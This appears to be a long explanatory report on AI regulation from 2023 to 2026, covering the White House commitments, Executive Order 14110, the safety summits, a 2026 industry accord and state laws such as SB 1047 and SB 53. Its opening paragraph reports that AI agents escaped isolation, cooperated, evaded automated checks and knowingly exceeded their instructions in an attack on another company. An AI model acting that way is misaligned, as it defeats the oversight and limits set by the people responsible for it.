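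Conclusions about extinction are much harder to draw. The agents had no evident plan to survive their test or gain lasting power, and the attack collapsed once most of them stopped running. They rarely tried to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks. A few showed restraint. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this as manipulation, and the first obeyed. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something far more harmful in other circumstances. The incident is therefore good evidence that AI agents can escape isolation, cooperate and knowingly exceed their instructions, but it provides little evidence about whether they could overpower a society that was trying to stop them.

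The first of these findings matters more for the timing of regulation. A little over three years passed between LeCun's discussion with Ng and the attack, while the US government took almost five years after Musk's speech just to appoint an advisory committee on AI. So even if the models of 2023 were harmless, it could have been a mistake to conclude that governments should wait.

The attack gave more support to the open-weight camp. The attacking models were closed ones, at a company with one of the largest safety teams in the industry, which supports the signatories' point that proprietary systems also go wrong. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* adds that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for its defence and turned to Chinese ones. Safeguards that block discussion of hacking can hinder the victim as well as the attacker. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for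 ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive asked for the details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power to build defences. Still, an open-weight model with the same abilities would have given anyone the means to repeat the attack, and no company could have switched it off.

### The opponents of 2026

In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The most prominent business leader to disagree was Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier models. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reported that he told CBS News the United States should move "as fast as we can" without releasing unsafe products.

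At a meeting on AI hosted by King Charles that month, Huang said that lawmakers should regulate products and not treat AI like social media (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*). This is almost the same position LeCun held in 2023, but Huang took it two months after an unreleased model had attacked another company. To defend it now, he would need to explain who should have prevented that attack. He might point to ordinary liability for the damage, which is a fair answer for a break-in at one company but not for a catastrophe.

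LeCun, who had left Meta by then, seemed more concerned about control than timing. In late 2025 he had accused Anthropic of using doubtful studies to frighten lawmakers into rules that would hurt open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Yet when the US government blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, he attacked the government. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes him comparing the move to a ban on the printing press and summarizing his position as "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no."

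In *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026), partners at the investment firm a16z argued that policymakers should regulate the uses of AI rather than its development until they better understand its marginal risks, meaning the danger that a model adds to what people could already do without it. Krzanich had also argued that it was too early to regulate, but he set no condition for when that would change. The partners' condition may never be met if regulators compare each model only with the one before. Suppose ten successive releases each raise the yearly chance of a serious attack by one percentage point. Each would look harmless compared with the last, but together they would raise the chance by ten points.

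The same partners made a newer argument that uncertainty about regulation was discouraging American companies from publishing models, and that China now dominated open-source AI partly for this reason. Regulation may explain some of that reluctance, but a company that has spent billions on a model also has a commercial reason not to give it away.

Competition with China had been part of the case against regulation for years. Krzanich raised it in 2018, and in 2023 Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. The argument has become more prominent as it has become harder to claim that it is too early to regulate. It also grows stronger as AI advances, because falling behind in a more powerful technology would be worse. But people who argue that AI is powerful enough to decide which country dominates the world can't easily dismiss it as a harmless household machine, as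 some of the earlier reassurance did.

Huang's own position on China is more complicated than the idea of a race suggests. In July 2026 he argued that American companies should remain free to use Chinese open-source models (Liang, *Jensen Huang, Silicon Valley pushback against ban on Chinese open source AI*, 2026). In December, before members of Congress questioned him, he defended selling Nvidia's chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He has long argued that America gains if the rest of the world builds on its technology. That may be so, but a government that believed every month of its lead mattered would be unlikely to sell its rival the equipment to catch up.

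Amodei takes the Chinese threat more seriously than Huang does but, unlike Huang, favors slowing down. ABC News quotes his claim that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer. He compared an agreement with China to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. Whether he is right depends on how far ahead American companies are and how quickly China would catch up during a slowdown. He admits that China's cooperation would be hard to get, and without it, a slowdown has to end before China catches up.

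## How have governments responded to the calls since 2023?

Governments moved much faster in 2023 than they had after Musk's 2017 speech to the governors. Within about five months of the extinction statement, the White House had obtained promises from 15 companies and ordered developers to report on their largest models, and 28 countries had signed a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI. But none of these measures let a government block the release of a model, and the White House order, the only one that was legally binding, lasted less than 15 months.

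### Eight promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration:

1. Test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking, using both their own staff and outsiders.
2. Share information about risks, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with governments and other companies.
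3. Protect the weights (trained parameters) of unreleased models from theft, including theft by employees.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance with watermarks.
6. Publish what their models can do, where they fail and what they should not be used for.
7. Research harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Use AI on major problems such as cancer and climate change.

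Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined the White House's voluntary AI commitments in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. IBM had told the Senate that AI did not need a new agency, and Meta's chief AI scientist opposed regulating research, but neither company had to give up its position to sign. Musk's xAI, which he had announced nine days before the first companies signed, never joined.

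The first three promises have the most to do with catastrophic risk. The companies accepted a general duty to make their products safe before release, but they set no standard for models to meet. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. GPT-4 was therefore exempt, and a company that never caught up with it would not have had to do anything. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

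### Did the companies keep their word?

Wang's team split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

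The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it lists fit the lower figure.) Eleven companies scored zero. Weak protection can be serious, because a thief who copies a model can ignore all of its developer's other safeguards. Some of the zeros are less alarming, because Meta gives away the weights of its main models and several of the other companies largely build on models that somebody else developed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies also have good reasons not to describe their security in public.

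Some of the high scores are misleading too. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, but many got full marks because they did not make audio or images. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies would probably have done this anyway to sell their models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal testing institute direct access to their models.

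The scores therefore measure how much evidence the companies published, so a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence got no credit for it. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody had scored the companies before July 2023. Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the White House, which created no way to monitor the commitments and did not ask for progress reports.

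### Musk asks the Senate for a referee

On 13 September 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held the first of nine closed "AI Insight Forums", where outsiders were meant to educate senators before they wrote any laws. His guests included Musk, Altman, Zuckerberg, Gates, Pichai and Huang, along with union leaders and a civil rights advocate. Schumer said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI.

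Musk told reporters that there was "overwhelming consensus" and that the industry needed a "referee" to make sure companies acted safely and in the public interest. He was still vague about what this referee could do. If it could stop companies' work or bar them from the field, as a football referee can stop play or send a player off, its powers would be close to licensing. Seven weeks later, at a summit in Britain, he described a third party that would observe the leading companies and raise the alarm if it had concerns. This was much closer to the "insight" he had asked the governors for in July 2017.

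The show of hands settled little because Schumer's question was so broad. Altman, who wanted licences, could answer yes, and so could an executive who only wanted existing regulators to look at AI. In 2024, a bipartisan group of senators published recommendations that included at least $32 billion of spending on AI development and safeguards. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports little follow-up.

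### The executive order and its threshold

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its rules for frontier AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. The rules applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure Anderljung and colleagues had suggested in July. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen.

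The usual rule of thumb gives an idea of how large a model had to be. For each token of training text, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and then needs roughly four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust itself. That makes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs about

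6 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is 10% below the threshold, so its developer would not have had to report it. With 17 trillion tokens, the total would have been 1.02 × 10²⁶, and the order would have applied. Under any fixed threshold, two nearly identical models can fall on different sides of the line, and a developer can avoid reporting by stopping training slightly early. The order also did not count the computing a model does after training, although developers found in 2024 that models solve harder problems when they are given more time to reason.

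Above the threshold, a company had to keep the Commerce Department informed about three things:

- its plans for training, and how it protected the process from tampering
- who held the model's weights, and how they were secured
- the results of safety tests, and what the company had done about them

Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report its location and computing power. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real clusters run well below full speed, so a month is a more realistic estimate. The government would therefore have known who could train a covered model, as well as who reported training one.

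These requirements covered only disclosure, so a company could report that its model had failed a safety test and then release it. But the order gave the government a legal right to the kind of insight that Musk had told the governors should come first.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Hardly any models are thought to have crossed the reporting threshold by then, so there was very little chance to find out whether the reports would have been useful. Grok 3, which Musk's company xAI released the following month, is one of the first models that outside estimates place above the threshold. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies' voluntary commitments outlived the order. Because a president can cancel a predecessor's order alone but needs Congress to repeal a law, there is a strong argument for putting such rules into a statute.

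### Bletchley and the first safety institutes

Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through problems of control as well as deliberate misuse. This was the closest governments had come to endorsing the company heads' warning, but the declaration did not oblige companies to do anything.

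The Bletchley summit's practical results were more modest but lasted longer. Britain turned an existing taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute within NIST, the government's standards body. Both were to test frontier models. Leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release, but the institutes had no power to demand access to a model or block its release. The countries at the summit also commissioned a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, which became the series that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

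A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a stronger promise. Sixteen companies, this time including xAI, agreed to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This amounts to a promise to pause when a model becomes too dangerous, but each company chose its own threshold and judged for itself whether it had crossed it. Many of the safety frameworks that companies now publish follow from this promise.

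Enthusiasm for the subject then faded. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint statement, and Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that month, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June, though both continued to test models.

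Some governments have passed binding rules. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and several US states have since passed laws on frontier AI. China has required companies since August 2023 to register public chatbots and similar services with regulators, and many must pass a security assessment first. China's rules are mainly about political and social control of what the services produce. But they show that a government can require approval before release without ending its country's AI industry, which Musk's critics in 2017 had doubted.

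### The accord of September 2026

When Amodei, Altman and Musk called for more government oversight in September 2026, Trump at first led the opposition. On 14 September he dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", ABC News reported. On 29 September he and six company leaders signed a two-page accord at the White House.

The other signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI, by then part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the first White House commitments in 2023, were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four "layers" that each company should put in place:

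1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment. The controls should cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check.
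4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They conceded that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

| | Commitments of 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Accord of 2026 |
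|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | 16 companies that signed | Any developer above 10²⁶ operations, and owners of very large clusters | Six companies that signed |
| Main duties | Test models, protect weights, share and publish information | Report training plans, security and test results | Controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee |
| Who gets the results | The public, governments or other companies, depending on the promise | The Commerce Department | A committee of the company's own board |
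| Penalty for ignoring it | None | Possible prosecution under the Defense Production Act | None |

The accord improves on the 2023 promises in two ways. It covers training, so it would apply to an unreleased model like the one behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It also gives specific people inside and outside the company the job of checking.

The checks are limited. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as the company intends, so a developer with weak controls that work as designed would pass. Each company also hires its own auditor, which invites the "evaluator shopping" that Anthropic's legislative framework had tried to prevent three months earlier. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government, so outsiders will find it as hard to verify compliance as Wang and colleagues did with the earlier promises.

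Nothing in the accord is directly enforceable. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of voluntary commitments. Trump called it "morally binding". At most, a company that lied to customers or investors about its audits might break general laws against deception, but it could avoid that by openly withdrawing from the accord.

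Trump said the companies would enforce the accord by restraining one another. "They're really going to be policing each other," he said, adding that their companies were at stake if something went wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord gives rivals no access to one another's laboratories, though, and a lapse during training may leave no trace outside, so they could miss lapses they have a motive to expose. In the two-firm game, a penalty makes a firm careful only if it expects to be caught. The threat to their companies had existed before September and had not prevented that summer's incidents.

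Opinion outside the industry was divided. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes one computer scientist at the University of Southern California who thought the accord balanced innovation with regulation, and another who was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". NPR also notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to. Amodei had wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company. He signed the accord, but said that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

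On 3 December, White House officials and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. Each company is to set up its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Standards for the controls and reviews by the boards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The deadlines make it easier to see which companies have fallen behind, which was difficult with the 2023 commitments, but there is still no penalty for missing a deadline.

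### What Trump wants

On the day he signed the accord, Trump also promised never to "stifle the growth of a technology that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". He described AI as a race with China with no second place. A week earlier, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI. Asked about further cooperation, Trump said, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," NPR reported. That leaves little room for the third step in Amodei's September plan, coordinating with authoritarian countries.

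President Trump signed an executive order the same day that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the federal government, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The government now uses the same term for a chatbot that helps with passport forms and for the far more capable systems that the 2025 statement called for banning.

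On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By mid-October the force had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord had not mentioned reporting incidents to the government.

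In early November Trump told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". These remarks conflict less if he objects mainly to fixed legal duties and is comfortable with pressure from the White House.

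His administration's conduct fits that reading. In June it had blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring government approval before a model's release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, the United States already has something like the licensing that Altman requested in 2023, but without published standards. Such a system can act quickly, which matters when models improve every few months. But companies cannot know in advance what they must prove, and officials can favour their friends. Amodei's June proposal included protections against such favouritism.

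### Congress by early December

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by the first week of December 2026. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus there, while Trump remained opposed to regulation. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the day of the White House accord. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, made much the same point to the Associated Press that Musk had made to the governors in 2017: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

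The proposals have become much more serious. Hashim and colleagues count three substantial frontier AI bills, one of them still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The draft, the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January, which improves the bills' prospects, but Trump could still veto them.

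Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. That delay is longer than the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's September forecast of a swarm that could take over the internet.

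## Did company leaders support actual bills?

Company leaders supported some bills, mostly the milder ones. Anthropic and OpenAI, and to some extent Meta, came to accept laws requiring developers to disclose information. In 2024, California lawmakers passed a stronger bill that would have forbidden the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Musk backed it and Anthropic hesitantly supported it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

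### OpenAI and the European AI Act

OpenAI was already lobbying on AI rules when Altman asked the US Senate for licensing in May 2023. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used European Commission documents to reconstruct the company's requests. EU lawmakers were considering whether general-purpose models should count as "high-risk", the category with the heaviest duties in the draft AI Act. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 to express concern about this, and the company sent a seven-page paper in September.

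"By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it conceded that customers could put the model to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google also wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply a model to a risky task, and not on the developer. OpenAI had more specific requests as well:

- Lawmakers should drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. OpenAI thought a duty to label such material was enough.
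- Drafting job descriptions or exam questions should not count as high-risk, although the first draft treated employment and education as sensitive areas.
- Developers should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.

The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. It gave developers of "foundation models" (powerful models trained on large amounts of data) a shorter list of duties, which OpenAI said it supported. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo. But much larger companies had lobbied for similar changes, so it is hard to know how much difference OpenAI made.

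The lobbying does not directly contradict what Altman told the Senate. He wanted licences for models above a high threshold. Researchers later suggested 10²⁶ training operations, and GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ by outside estimates, roughly one three-hundredth of that. Someone could consistently believe that GPT-3 needed no special rules and that a far more capable successor would need a licence. More damagingly, a Commission official told Perrigo that OpenAI's staff never said at the 2022 meeting what good regulation would look like. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but opposed proposals to make them the legal minimum.

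In May 2023, the same month he testified before the Senate, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. He soon withdrew the remark and said the company had no plans to leave.

The last dispute over the Act involved two European start-ups that had never asked for strict rules, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. In the autumn of 2023 they campaigned against binding duties for foundation models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wanted the law to cover products and not the underlying models, much as LeCun did. In November the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. Parliament refused, and in December the negotiators agreed on binding rules.

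Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's 2023 executive order. The start-ups did win lighter duties for developers of open-weight models below the Act's threshold.

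In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code that showed developers one way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation. Companies conceded little by signing, because the Act's duties applied to all of them anyway.

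### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, along with some expensive modified versions of them. In the final text, a developer had to:

1. write a safety plan before training, and follow it
2. be able to shut the model down completely
3. assess whether the model could help cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure
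4. not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm
5. hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours

SB 1047 required less than Altman had requested from the Senate 15 months earlier. He had wanted an agency that could refuse or withdraw licences, but the bill didn't require developers to have one. They assessed the risk themselves, and the state's attorney general could sue them.

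OpenAI nevertheless opposed the bill in August 2024. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the federal government should make rules about dangers to national security, and that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so moving its headquarters would not exempt a developer. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote of Altman, "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it." OpenAI said they had misrepresented its position.

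Kwon's preference for federal rules fits Altman's earlier request to the Senate for a national or global agency. OpenAI also endorsed a Senate bill that summer to give the federal AI Safety Institute a basis in law. But that bill left testing voluntary, and Congress was nowhere near requiring anything like a licence, so in practice OpenAI was asking California to wait for a law that was not expected soon.

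Anthropic's position changed as lawmakers amended the bill. In July it asked them to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to stop the state from penalising poor precautions before any harm had occurred. It argued that safety practices were too new for officials to prescribe, and that companies would take care if they expected to be liable for a catastrophe. The request was odd for a company worried about catastrophes, because liability takes effect only after the harm, and Amodei had asked the Senate a year earlier for mandatory tests before release. Lawmakers removed the agency and limited the attorney general's powers. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

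Google and Meta opposed the bill throughout. Meta mainly objected that the bill could make the developer of an open-weight model responsible for what strangers did with a copy. Any law of this kind faces this problem, as LeCun and Mozilla's letter had argued, and the amendments only partly solved it.

Musk supported SB 1047. On 26 August he said it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, adding that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. This was a much better test of his sincerity than his 2017 speech to the governors, because the bill imposed specific duties and xAI was building models large enough to be subject to them.

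More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, including some from companies that opposed it. He vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. He then asked a group of experts to advise on a different approach, including Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill.

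### The disclosure laws that followed

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly one year after the veto. It became the pattern for laws in two other states.

| Bill | Main duties of the largest developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Follow a safety plan, keep a means of shutdown, hire an annual auditor, do not release models with an unreasonable risk | Vetoed in September 2024 |
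| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar disclosure, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Signed in July 2026, in force from January 2027 |

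SB 53 applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state can penalise a company that breaks its own published framework, so voluntary commitments become legally binding for as long as they remain in the framework. The law does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model, and a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

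SB 53's penalties are much smaller than those in SB 1047, the vetoed bill. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have brought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face the main duties. In the two-firm game, a penalty works only if it exceeds what a company gains by going fast, and a frontier developer could easily gain more than $1 million by releasing a model a few days early.

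Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The investment firm a16z and several trade groups fought it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government, but it did not oppose the bill outright. After the bill became law, Meta called it a positive step and OpenAI welcomed that it left room for federal rules.

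During that fight, OpenAI also sent a subpoena to Encode, a small advocacy group that supported SB 53. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said the subpoena demanded his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it was investigating who had funded groups that took Musk's side in his lawsuit against the company. That explanation is possible, since Encode had filed a brief in the case, but it doesn't explain the demand for messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee who worked on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

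New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version, which assembly member Alex Bores co-wrote, would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought it was too broad. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it largely on the model of SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic then spoke in its favour while asking for a national law.

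The Illinois law restores one part of SB 1047, the requirement that large frontier developers undergo independent annual audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted that it is the first state law to require such audits. Lawmakers in both California and New York passed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but no state has yet enacted one.

### May the states regulate at all?

These state laws matter more because Congress has passed nothing comparable. Congress could also override them through federal preemption. A company may reasonably prefer one national rule to 50 different ones, but if Congress overrode the state laws without passing its own, companies would be subject to neither.

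In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt AI companies from state laws if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety rules to replace them. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to keep the ban. Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", and asked for a federal disclosure law instead. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

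Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were looking for another way to get the language through Congress. They failed to get it into the annual defence bill. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered too burdensome. States with those laws could lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

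The White House also pushed Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fiefia then ran for the state senate, campaigning against the influence of AI money. He won in June and said he would keep working on AI policy.

By June 2026, the argument had moved from whether Congress should override state laws to what it should offer in return. That month, a House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a shorter override, limited to three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The draft also included federal measures, such as writing existing programmes into law. One safety group still thought it did too little about the "dangers of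 advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### Two political networks

Both sides put large sums into the 2026 elections, mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and a few wealthy individuals to super PACs and related groups by late September.

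The larger network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The founders of a16z, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The network and its affiliates put their total at more than $140 million by April, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026).

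Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million in February to a related non-profit, Public First Action, and announced another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group that supports AI* (2026). Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in February it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others shaped AI policy. Anthropic also said the group opposed federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate national safeguards.

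Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic did not allow the non-profit to spend the company's money on elections. This restriction matters less than it sounds, because paying for a group's policy work frees other donors' money for campaigns.

Leading the Future made an example of Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress in New York. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

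Fortune (2026) concluded after that primary that a slow Congress helps Leading the Future and that a patchwork of state laws helps Anthropic's side. The first claim is doubtful, because when Congress does nothing, the state laws that Leading the Future wants to override remain in force. A slow Congress helps it only if the states are slow too, or if the administration manages to stop them.

### The November results

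AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, most of it before the general election. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Sataua and White (2026) tracked the super PACs' money in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, and the table shows some of the races they covered.

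| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and an allied committee: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Conceded |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
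| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
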